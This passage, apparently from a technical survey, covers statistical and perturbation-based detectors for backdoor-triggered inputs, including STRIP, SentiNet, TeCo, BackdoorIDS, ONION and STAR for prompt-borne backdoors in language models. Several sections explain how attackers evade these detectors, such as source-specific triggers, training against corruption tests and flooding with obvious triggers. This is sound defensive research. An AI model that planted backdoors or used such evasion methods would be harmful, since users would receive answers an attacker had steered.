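A limit on the FPR does not ensure that the detector catches anything. A detector that flags 1% of inputs at random meets a 1% FPR limit, and its TPR is also 1%. Xian and colleagues note that no guarantee about the TPR is possible without an assumption about the triggered inputs.

With such an assumption, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best detector, which scores an input by how probable it is among triggered inputs divided by how probable it is among clean ones. Xian and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which clean inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and covariance Σ, the classifier is linear with weights θ, and the trigger adds a fixed vector γ of known length. Of all vectors of that length, the one that points along θ moves inputs into the target class most effectively. If the attacker uses that vector, the defender can compute it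 from the weights.

In this case, the best score reduces to γᵀΣ⁻¹x, which measures the input x along a single direction. But neural networks are not linear, and real attackers don't have to choose the most effective trigger. For practical use, Xian and colleagues replace this score with a Mahalanobis distance based on a shrunk covariance. This distance does not use the trigger's direction, so the proof that the first score is optimal does not apply to it.

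#### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on the trigger prevalence π:

share of real alarms = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table shows the result for a million inputs and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%.

| Trigger prevalence π | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
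| 0.001% | 9.5 | 10,000 | about 0.1% |

In the earlier service, where ten of the ten million daily images carry the trigger, this detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the image to a second model, but no team of people could investigate every alarm.

A stricter threshold requires many more trusted inputs. For half of the alarms to be real at a prevalence of 0.001%, the FPR must be about 0.00095%, even if the TPR stays at 95%. When δ is 0.05, the exact rule requires about 3/α trusted inputs, or about 315,000 here. The defender also doesn't know π, so can't tell which FPR to aim for.

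### Limiting false alarms as a share of all alarms

A defender can instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. If there are no alarms, that share counts as zero. Online procedures control the FDR by changing the threshold as inputs arrive, and they don't require the poisoning rate π.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, describe the standard approach. The defender gives each input t its own level aₜ, chosen before seeing that input, and raises an alarm if its p-value is at most aₜ. The expected number of false alarms is then at most the sum of the levels. A procedure called LORD++ keeps

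(a₁ + … + aₜ) / (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none)

below the target. The levels use up a budget, and alarms after the first replenish it. Frequent attacks therefore make the detector more sensitive, and long quiet periods make it less so. If the budget runs low, the levels become so small that the detector hardly ever raises an alarm, a problem known as α-death.

Periods without an attack are difficult because every alarm in them is false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is then the chance of raising any alarm. A target of 10% therefore allows at most a 10% chance of even one alarm over the whole period, however many inputs arrive.

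#### Dependent p-values

LORD++ requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Conformal p-values from one trusted set are not independent, because unusually low trusted scores make every later p-value smaller. Bates and colleagues found that the correlation between the p-values of any two clean inputs is only 1/(n + 2). They also proved that the dependence is the kind allowed if the clean inputs are independent of each other and of the trusted set. As a result, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard offline method, still controls the FDR on average over trusted sets. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that LORD++ also works under this kind of dependence. But real requests often arrive in bursts of similar inputs, which can depend on each other in other ways.

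Even a tiny correlation matters when a defender combines many p-values, as Fisher's method does to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues calculated how often this test raises a false alarm on large batches of clean inputs. When the batch is three times as large as the trusted set, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. For the worst tenth of trusted sets, the rate is above 71%.

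#### Using e-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the input is clean. The chance that a clean input has an e-value of 1/a or more is therefore at most a, so the defender can raise an alarm when the e-value reaches 1/aₜ.

Zhang and colleagues use e-values in a procedure called e-LORD. If Rⱼ is the number of alarms after j inputs, e-LORD keeps the following sum below the target:

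a₁/(R₀ + 1) + a₂/(R₁ + 1) + … + aₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

To see why this limits the FDR, suppose that clean input j raises an alarm. The total number of alarms is then at least Rⱼ₋₁ + 1, so this false alarm adds at most 1/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1) to the false share. Its probability is at most aⱼ, so its expected contribution is at most aⱼ/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1). Adding up these contributions gives the sum above.

The argument assumes that each clean input's e-value averages at most 1 given all earlier decisions. Using the same trusted set for every input can violate this assumption, because earlier false alarms suggest that the set's scores are too low. Xu and Ramdas's older e-LOND procedure avoids the problem by dividing the budget among the inputs in advance. It controls the FDR under any dependence, but Zhang and colleagues found that it detects less.

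The e-values can be computed from ranks. For example, an input could have an e-value of n + 1 if it scores higher than all n trusted inputs, and 0 otherwise. A clean input has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the average e-value for clean inputs is exactly 1. No e-value based only on ranks can be higher than n + 1.

This upper limit makes rare attacks very hard to detect. Suppose the service with ten million images a day uses e-LOND with a target of 10% and divides the budget evenly over one day. Each image gets a level of one in 100 million, so the first alarm requires an e-value of 100 million and about 100 million trusted inputs. With the same settings, a service with 1,000 requests a day needs an e-value of 10,000 for its first alarm and only 100 after 99 alarms. If half of its requests carry the trigger, the threshold can fall quickly, but the service still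 needs about 10,000 trusted inputs to raise the first alarm.

The defender could get larger e-values by assuming a specific distribution for clean inputs, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. An attacker can also increase the number of false alarms that the target permits by sending many obvious triggered inputs, which raise the total number of alarms.

#### How many inputs were triggered

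Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, point out that the FDR is only an average. The actual share of false alarms may vary widely around it, and most procedures guarantee the average only at times fixed in advance. They propose a method that keeps a running lower bound on the number of inputs for which the null hypothesis is false. To be 95% confident, the defender does the following for each new input:

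1. Multiply its e-value with all the earlier ones still in use.
2. If the product is 20 or more, raise the lower bound by 1 and discard the largest e-value.

In the paper's example, the first five e-values are 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. The product of the first two is 20, so the lower bound becomes 1 and the method discards the 5. The product of the other four is 22.4, so the bound becomes 2. The defender can be 95% confident that at least two of the five inputs are not clean, without knowing which ones, even though none of the five values reaches 20, the level a test of a single input would require.

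This could be enough to justify withdrawing a model. The bound remains valid however long the defender continues, even for subsets chosen after looking at the data, such as all the inputs from one account. Like e-LORD, the method needs e-values that average at most 1 given the past. It is just as sensitive to changes in traffic, because the bound counts any input that does not come from the clean distribution.

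### Limiting missed poison instead

A defender who has examples of the attack can reverse the test and take "poisoned" as the null hypothesis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, do this for the training data of models that learn to match images with captions. In the attacks they study, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and replaces their captions with ones that name the target, such as a banana. Their method, CASCADE, has two stages:

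1. Measure how poorly each caption matches its image, with the help of a captioning model. Take the 100 worst matches as a reference set of poisoned pairs, set aside those that are clearly clean, and leave the rest undecided.
2. Score each undecided caption by its average dissimilarity to the reference captions. Calculate a conformal p-value from the scores of the reference captions, and accept the pair as clean if the p-value is small.

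The guarantee now limits misses. If the defender accepts only pairs with p-values of at most 5%, each poisoned pair that reaches the second stage has at most a 5% chance of passing as clean. The FPR has no guaranteed limit, and a method that rejected every pair would also meet the limit on misses.

The guarantee assumes that the reference set is a fair sample of the poisoned pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the 100 worst matches does not give a fair sample, but they argue that the approximation is good because 92% to 98% of the chosen pairs were really poisoned. Those percentages show that the set contained few clean pairs, but even a set made up entirely of poisoned pairs could be biased towards the most obvious cases. This bias may have little effect in their main tests, where the poisoned captions came from a few templates, so a caption's wording probably depends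 little on how badly it matches its image.

CASCADE also depends on poison being present. In a clean dataset, the 100 worst matches would all be clean, and the second stage would look for captions that resemble them.

In tests with nine attacks that poisoned 0.5% of a dataset of about 3.3 million pairs, CASCADE had an average AUROC of 0.987. A cut-off that caught every poisoned pair would have flagged an average of 5.8% of the clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged pairs would then be poisoned, but false alarms do little harm when the defender is cleaning training data. Training on the pairs that CASCADE kept reduced the average ASR from 80% to 0.12%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data.

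Chen, Li and colleagues say that CASCADE is hard to extend to inputs at deployment. Before the first attack, the defender would have nothing to put in the reference set, and false alarms could block legitimate requests.

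## Can a triggered input be found by altering it?

A defender who has only one input can still run the model on many altered copies of it. If a trigger determines the model's answer, the rest of the input matters little, so changes that leave the trigger intact should not change the answer. The answer to a clean input depends on many features and should change more easily. Several detectors therefore score how the output changes across the altered copies. Computing the score doesn't require the poisoning rate or any other incoming inputs, and the defender can set the alarm threshold from trusted inputs, as in the previous section.

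### Mixing the input with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, make the copies by blending the input with trusted images:

1. Draw N trusted images at random. The main experiments use N = 100.
2. Blend each one with the input, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the model on every blend to get the probabilities y₁ to y_M of the M classes.
4. Compute the entropy of each blend, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.
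5. Average the N entropies and flag the input if the average is below the threshold.

The table works through one clean and one triggered input, with invented probabilities for three classes and only four blends.

| Blend | Clean input | Entropy | Triggered input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.47 | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.14 |
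| 4 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.95 | | 0.08 |

In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, a threshold of 0.28 gave a false positive rate of 1%. That threshold would flag the triggered input here and let the clean one through.

The score measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, so it can be low even when the predictions differ between blends. If the model gave a 99% probability to bird for one blend, aeroplane for the next and cat for the third, the average entropy would be only 0.08. This may explain why STRIP did worst on handwritten digits, where clean inputs had an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits marked with a small square but didn't miss any triggered images in the other four tests.

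Gao, Xu and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of trusted images. When the defender wants very few false alarms, this method can give a negative threshold, as it does for the digits with the square at an FPR of 0.05%. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would never raise an alarm. A threshold based on ranks avoids this problem, but the exact rule in the previous section would need about 6,000 trusted images.

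Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, cut out the part of the image that decides the answer and try it on other images:

1. Find the decisive region with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients to map the parts of an image that support a class. To narrow the region, subtract the maps for other plausible classes.
2. Paste the region onto 100 trusted images and count how many now get the same label as the input.
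3. Fill the same area of the trusted images with random noise and record the model's average confidence.
4. Compare both numbers with those of clean inputs, and flag the input if they are unusually high.

Replacing the region with noise of the same size shows whether the region changes labels because of its content or its size. A large clean region can change labels by hiding the object underneath, but the noise would hide it too and lower the model's confidence. If the region is a small trigger, it changes the labels, but noise in its place has little effect.

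SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks on a face-recognition network and flagged 0.3% of clean images. On a road-sign detector, where the trigger was a yellow flower stuck on a stop sign, it caught 85% and flagged 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to coarse Grad-CAM maps, which probably include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. The method is also designed only for triggers confined to a small part of the image, not for patterns that cover all of it.

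### Triggers that work only on some classes

Source-specific backdoors defeat both methods. The table gives the false positive rates Tang and colleagues measured with the threshold set to catch 95% of triggered images.

| Detector | Images | FPR, ordinary backdoor | FPR, source-specific backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Traffic signs | 1.82% | 75.4% |
| SentiNet | Traffic signs | 0.08% | 82.6% |
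| STRIP | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 85.9% |

SentiNet did only slightly better than guessing, since a detector that flagged 95% of all images at random would have an FPR of 95%. It failed even though Tang and colleagues gave it the exact trigger, so it didn't have to search for one. The trigger has no effect on an image from the wrong class, and most of the trusted images came from the wrong classes.

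Blending fails for a related reason, as the second picture obscures the source-class features that the trigger needs. If classes were equally common, a random blend would add another image of the source class only about one time in 43 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign, and one time in ten for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. This fits the lower FPR on CIFAR-10.

Tang and colleagues also tested STRIP by blending each input only with images from the source class, an advantage that no real defender has. The false positive rate fell to 54.2% on traffic signs and 11.3% on CIFAR-10. Blending two images obscures some of the features of each, even when both show the same kind of sign.

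Gao, Xu and colleagues had already seen the problem in their own test of a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropies, but the researchers concluded that a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference. They excluded source-specific backdoors from their threat model.

### Altering the image on its own

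Other methods alter the input without using a second image. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five brighter copies of the image by multiplying its pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping them at the maximum. The score is the share of copies that the model gives the same label as the original, and a high score suggests a trigger. The defender needs only the predicted labels, so the method works on a model behind a commercial interface.

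The score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If 5% of clean images kept their label in all five copies, the defender could not set an FPR of 1%, because even the strictest usable threshold would flag that 5%. Images of some classes also keep their labels more readily than others, so a second version of the method adjusts each score using a few trusted images of the predicted class. This can make false alarms more even across classes, but images of the same class still have only six possible scores.

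Guo, Li and colleagues support SCALE-UP with a proof that, in a simplified model, triggered images keep the attacker's label when brightened, in the limit where there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones. Real attacks poison a much smaller share of the data, and many still succeeded against SCALE-UP in Abad and colleagues' tests.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that capping pixel values at the maximum can cause both false alarms and missed triggers. A clean image that is purely black and white doesn't change when its pixel values are multiplied, so it keeps its label and causes a false alarm. A white trigger on a light background disappears when the background also turns white, so the label changes and the detector misses the trigger.

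#### Altering the model instead

Hou and colleagues get around the limit on pixel values by amplifying the network's weights. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise a feature a and then rescale it with two learned numbers, γ and β:

b = γ(a − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

IBD-PSC multiplies the parameters γ and β by 1.5, first in the network's last few batch normalization layers and then in more and more of them, which produces a series of amplified models. Its score is the average confidence of these models in the label the original model predicted. In backdoored networks, this confidence falls quickly for clean images as more layers are amplified, but hardly changes for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, it falls at about the same rate for both.

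A theorem in the paper suggests why. If the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, making them large enough causes the model to assign every input to the attacker's class. Triggered inputs are already assigned to that class, so their label doesn't change. Clean images that really belong to the class also keep their label, so the false alarms could fall mainly on them.

#### Comparing kinds of damage

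Methods that look for stable predictions rely on the trigger surviving the alteration, and some triggers don't. When Guo, Li and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989 against an ordinary patch, 0.475 against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and 0.498 against ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image. Blending probably disrupts these subtler triggers, so the prediction for the triggered image is no longer stable.

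*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether an input's label is more stable under some types of corruption than others. Its method, TeCo, applies 15 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. For each type, it records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The input's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

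Suppose every type of corruption changes a clean image's label at level 3 or 4. The score is then at most about 0.5. If seven types change a triggered image's label at level 1 and the other eight never change it, the score is about 2.5. A fragile trigger can therefore still produce a high score, as long as some corruptions damage it much more than others.

Across seven attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, TeCo's AUROC ranged from 0.868 to 0.953 and STRIP's from 0.283 to 0.973. STRIP's lowest score is far worse than guessing because the model's predictions were usually less certain for blends of triggered images than for blends of clean ones. TeCo also did poorly in some tests, such as one on another network where its AUROC against a simple patch was 0.682. All these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, so they don't show how well TeCo works at lower rates.

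TeCo needs no trusted data to compute its score, but choosing a threshold without such data makes it less accurate. Liu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 1 for every dataset and attack, which classified about 79% of images correctly on average. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, TeCo ranked the images well for one network, with an average AUROC of 0.969, but the fixed threshold was in the wrong place and classified only 65% of them correctly.

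An attacker can also train the model to respond evenly to corruption. For one type of invisible trigger on CIFAR-10, this training cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR fell only from 97% to 92%. With a patch trigger, the attacker had to accept a much larger drop in ASR. The same training left TeCo's AUROC at about 0.91 on traffic signs and CIFAR-100.

### Finding the smallest pattern that is enough

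The methods above use alterations fixed in advance. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, search for the largest part of an image that they can remove without changing the model's output. Their method, cognitive distillation, gives each pixel a mask value m between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with random noise. It adjusts the mask to minimise

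change in the model's output + α × (sum of the mask values) + β × (roughness of the mask)

The first term preserves the output, the second removes as many pixels as possible, and the third keeps the mask smooth. Here α is the weight on the mask's size and is unrelated to the FPR. The detector flags an image if its mask values have an unusually small sum, which means a small pattern was enough to produce the output.

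The method also works on many triggers that cover the whole image, because the model uses only part of them. To check this, Huang, Ma and colleagues took eight such triggers, kept only the parts the masks selected, about 40% of the image, and trained new models on these reduced triggers. The backdoors worked about as well as before.

The threshold for use after deployment is a chosen number of standard deviations below the average mask size of trusted images. The defender needs the network's gradients and must run a separate optimisation for every input. A source-specific backdoor might also weaken the signal, because the smallest sufficient pattern would have to include features of the source class as well as the trigger.

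#### One image as its own batch

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn a single image into a batch that the defender can cluster. They protect vision encoders, networks that convert an image into a representation for use by other models. An encoder doesn't have to output a label, so the method works on the representations themselves:

1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and cover the 256 patches one at a time in random order.
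2. Keep the first three-quarters of the resulting sequence, about 190 images, and compute the representation of each.
3. Average the distances between the first five representations, and multiply the result by a constant s to get a radius.
4. Cluster the whole sequence with DBSCAN, using that radius.
5. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

Covering a few patches of a triggered image barely changes its representation, because the trigger still largely determines it. The first five representations are very close together, so the radius is tiny. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the encoder starts responding to the rest of the picture and the representation changes sharply, which creates a second cluster. A clean image's representation changes more gradually from the beginning, so the radius is larger and the representations usually form one cluster.

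Earlier clustering methods fail when triggered inputs are rare because the attacker determines the sizes of the two groups. Here the sizes depend on when masking stops the trigger from working, which depends on the masking order and the trigger's size. Even if only one input in ten million carries the trigger, that input's sequence of masked images can contain dozens with a working trigger and dozens without.

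A trigger small enough to fit inside a single patch could still escape detection. There is a one in four chance that the first three-quarters of the sequence never covers it, so the representation might never jump. A larger trigger spans several patches and is much less likely to remain intact.

The paper's comparison covers five combinations of attack and encoder. PatchProcessing drops and shuffles patches and checks whether the label changes. DeDe trains a decoder on other images and measures how badly it reconstructs the input. Each cell lists the true positive rate (TPR) followed by the false positive rate (FPR).

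| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% / 17.4% | 84.3% / 22.7% | 89.0% / 18.5% |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 82.8% / 19.2% | 74.7% / 25.1% | 69.9% / 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% / 28.4% | 63.1% / 31.8% | 70.2% / 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% / 25.8% | 83.0% / 26.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% / 23.8% | 41.0% / 27.5% | 7.0% / 29.7% |

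BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images in every test, but its false alarms would make it hard to use as a filter. In a service that handles ten million images a day, false positive rates between 17% and 28% would mean about two to three million false alarms daily. Even with triggers in 5% of the test images, only 523 of the 2,661 images it flagged in the Drupe test were triggered. The system's accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 56% if flagged clean images are counted as errors.

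BackdoorIDS missed 109 triggered images in the Drupe test. The trigger failed on about half of them, so those misses matter less, though the TPR counts every miss equally.

A larger s makes a single cluster more likely, which reduces false alarms but also lowers TPR somewhat. Huang, Li and colleagues set s to 5 for the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 encoders and to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, which were pretrained on large collections. The detector runs without trusted images, but a defender who has none can't tell what FPR a given s will produce with a new encoder.

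### Deleting words from a text

A text detector can delete words instead of covering patches. ONION assumes that the attacker has inserted a trigger word that doesn't fit the sentence. It measures this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. *MSDT*, a paper on text backdoors from 2022, gives the score of word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Suppose the sentence "The film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. If it falls to 60 without "cf", that word scores 340. If it rises to 430 without "film", that word scores −30.

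ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. A threshold of 0 would remove only "cf" from the example. *MSDT* reports thresholds from −100 to 0, and at −100 ONION would remove "film" too. *WeDef* (2022) tunes the threshold on held-out data with correct labels. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns ONION into a detector for whole texts by flagging any text whose perplexity changes a lot when a word is deleted.

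ONION never runs the protected model. It uses GPT-2, a small, older language model, to check whether the text is natural, so a typo or a rare name can look as suspicious as a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that in the original experiments ONION cut the attack success rate by more than 40% on average and clean accuracy by about 1%. The paper also reports that ONION fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern or a replaced word, because there is no odd word to delete.

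*Expose Backdoors on the Way* describes another text method, RAP, which does test the protected model. RAP adds a word to the text and constructs a perturbation around it that lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but has little effect on triggered ones. Like STRIP, it relies on the trigger influencing the model more than whatever the defender adds.

### Taking the prompt away

Some attacks on language models place the whole backdoor in the prompt. A third-party service that forwards questions to a commercial model could, for example, add hidden instructions that lead the model through plausible reasoning to a wrong answer. The weights and training data are clean, so there is no poisoning rate.

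Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, detect such attacks by comparing the model's reasoning with and without the prompt. For each token rₜ of the reasoning, they compute

sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt and earlier reasoning) − log P(rₜ | earlier reasoning)

A high value of s means the token was likely only because of the prompt. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.01 without it, s is 4.5. If the probability without the prompt is 0.6 instead, the token was already fairly likely, and s is only 0.4.

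STAR adds up the evidence with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a sequence:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The constant k sets how much influence from the prompt counts as normal. If k is 1, the first token in the example raises g by 3.5, and the second lowers it by 0.6. The detector ignores the first few tokens, whose probabilities are unstable without a prompt, and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

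Prompts without a trigger also make their answers more likely. A question about 37 apples makes "37" likely in the reasoning, where it would be unlikely without the question. STAR limits this effect by keeping the earlier reasoning in both calculations, so a detail raises the score mainly when it first appears. A long prompt with many unusual details could still raise the score.

On Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.988 across three attacks and five sets of reasoning questions. ONION's ranged from 0.32 to 0.98 on the same tests. The AUROC of Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to check whether its reasoning supports its answer, ranged from 0.59 to nearly 1.

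The F1 scores again show that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In one test with Qwen3 8B on math questions, STAR had an AUROC of 0.9997 but an F1 of only 0.61. Since almost every attack scored higher than almost every clean prompt, the threshold was probably too low for that test.

### What the extra runs cost

The table lists how many extra model runs each method needs per input. The last column shows whether the method uses trusted inputs to compute its score or set its usual threshold. A defender who wants a guaranteed FPR needs trusted inputs with every method.

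| Method | Extra runs per input | Access to the protected model | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 10–100 | Class probabilities | For blending and the threshold |
| SentiNet | 200 for each region tested, plus the search for regions | Weights | 100 images |
| SCALE-UP | 5 | Labels | Optional, a few images per class |
| TeCo | Up to 75 | Labels | None |
| IBD-PSC | One for each amplified model | Weights | A few images |
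| Cognitive distillation | One forward and one backward pass for each optimisation step | Weights | For the threshold |
| ONION | One for each word and one for the whole text, all on GPT-2 | None | To tune the threshold |
| BackdoorIDS | About 190 | Representations | None |
| STAR | 1, after the answer | Token probabilities | None |

The delay is often shorter than you would expect from these numbers, because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough for STRIP to separate clean images from triggered ones completely. The ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent finding the region. BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds on the smallest encoder and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA-1.5, which already takes 9.9 seconds to answer.

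Running copies in parallel saves time but not computation. For the service with ten million images a day, BackdoorIDS would require about 1.9 billion extra runs of the encoder each day. The defender could run a fast test such as SCALE-UP on every image, then run a test that needs more computation only on the images the first one flags. This would reduce both the computation and the false alarms, but the second test would never examine the triggered images that the first one missed.

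## Can a triggered input be found by comparing it with trusted examples?

The detectors in the previous section alter an input and measure how the output changes. A defender who can read the network's internal activations can instead compare the unaltered input with trusted examples. They record the activations that trusted examples normally produce, then score each new input by how far its activations depart from that record. The simplest methods compute this score from the same run that produces the model's answer.

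Mechanistic anomaly detection means testing whether a model produced an output for the same reason as on trusted inputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the idea with a model that predicts security cameras will show a diamond still in its vault. Normally the model predicts this because the diamond will still be there, but it could make the same prediction if it expected a thief to swap the diamond for a fake. ARC distinguishes mechanistic anomaly detection from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can handle an unusual input normally and an ordinary one abnormally.

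Backdoors are a convenient test case because a researcher can build a model that reaches the same answer in two known ways. The CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section labels a bird "bird" because of features such as its wings, and a marked aeroplane "bird" because of the mark. ARC has not yet precisely defined a "reason", so the detectors below measure substitutes for it, such as the distance between representations.

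### Distance from the trusted mean

Xian and colleagues take the representation φ(x) that the network computes just before its final classification step. From 1,000 trusted inputs they calculate a mean μ and a covariance S, and then score each new input by

s(x) = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

M = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/d is the average variance across dimensions, and I is the identity matrix. The shrinkage level β lies between 0 and 1. When β is 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and when β is 1, it ranks inputs by their Euclidean distance from the mean.

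Shrinkage is necessary because inverting a covariance matrix magnifies its errors. Suppose clean features have a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions. With 1,000 trusted inputs, the estimated variances range from about 0.08 to 2.9 by chance. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so a deviation in one direction can count 36 times as much as an equal deviation in another. Shrinkage with β = 0.5 narrows the range to 0.54 to 1.97 and reduces the ratio to below 4. If there are fewer trusted inputs than dimensions, some estimated variances are zero and S has no inverse.

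The table gives the AUROC of this score against ten attacks, averaged over ten runs, with plain distance and STRIP for comparison.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: shrunk Mahalanobis | Plain distance | STRIP | Traffic signs: shrunk Mahalanobis | Plain distance | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blended, a faint second picture | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
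| TrojanNN, a patch tuned to the network | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| SIG, a clean-label wave pattern | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Dynamic, a new pattern for each image | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SSBA, a hidden pattern for each image | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| TaCT, source-specific | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
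| Adaptive Blend | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Against SSBA on traffic signs, plain distance has an AUROC of 0.22, so triggered images tend to lie closer to the trusted mean than clean ones. The Mahalanobis score reaches 0.99 on the same images. The trigger probably moves an image along directions where clean images hardly vary, and plain distance gives those directions too little weight.

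The score's AUROC is lowest on traffic signs against TaCT (0.71) and SIG (0.76). TaCT is the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues, who found that its poisoned representations overlap with clean ones. SIG's trigger worked on only about 80% of images. If the detector could not distinguish the other 20% from clean images, its AUROC could not exceed 0.90, so failed triggers can explain only part of the low result for SIG.

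An AUROC of 0.71 is close to useless at a strict threshold. If clean and triggered scores were normally distributed with the same spread, it would correspond to a TPR of only 6% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 56% for an AUROC of 0.96 and 83% for 0.99.

The same score works on text because it needs only a representation of the input. On film reviews, it detected two attacks better than STRIP did. For one of those attacks, SOS, two simpler scores computed from the same representations outperformed it.

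### Features that are active together

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) focus on dynamic backdoors, in which every image gets its own trigger. They argue that these triggers shift the mean of the representations too little for a method like SCAn to detect them. They also question SCAn's assumption that features are normally distributed, because about 60% of the features they tested failed a standard normality test.

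Their method, Beatrix, examines which features occur together. A layer of an image network produces many feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each place in the image. If aᵢ is the i-th map written out as a list of numbers, the entries of the Gram matrix are

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢₖaⱼₖ, summed over all places k

An entry is large if two features are active in the same places. For example, the maps (2, 0) and (2, 0) give an entry of 4, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) give 0. Each map has an average of 1, so averages alone would not distinguish the two pairs.

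Beatrix also uses higher orders of the matrix:

Gᵢⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ = (Σ aᵢₖᵖaⱼₖᵖ)^(1/p)

A higher order p gives more weight to places where both features are strong. If both maps are (3, 1), the first place supplies 90% of the sum at order 1 and 99% at order 2. The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, compute Gram matrices of several orders from the trusted inputs.
2. Record the typical value of each entry and how much it usually varies.
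3. Compute the same matrices for the new input, and measure how far they are from those of the class that the model predicts.
4. Flag the input if this deviation is large compared with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of trusted scores from their median.

Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% against dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. A previous detector of unfamiliar inputs used Gram matrices up to order 10, but Ma and colleagues found it slower and less robust at detecting triggers, and they use lower orders.

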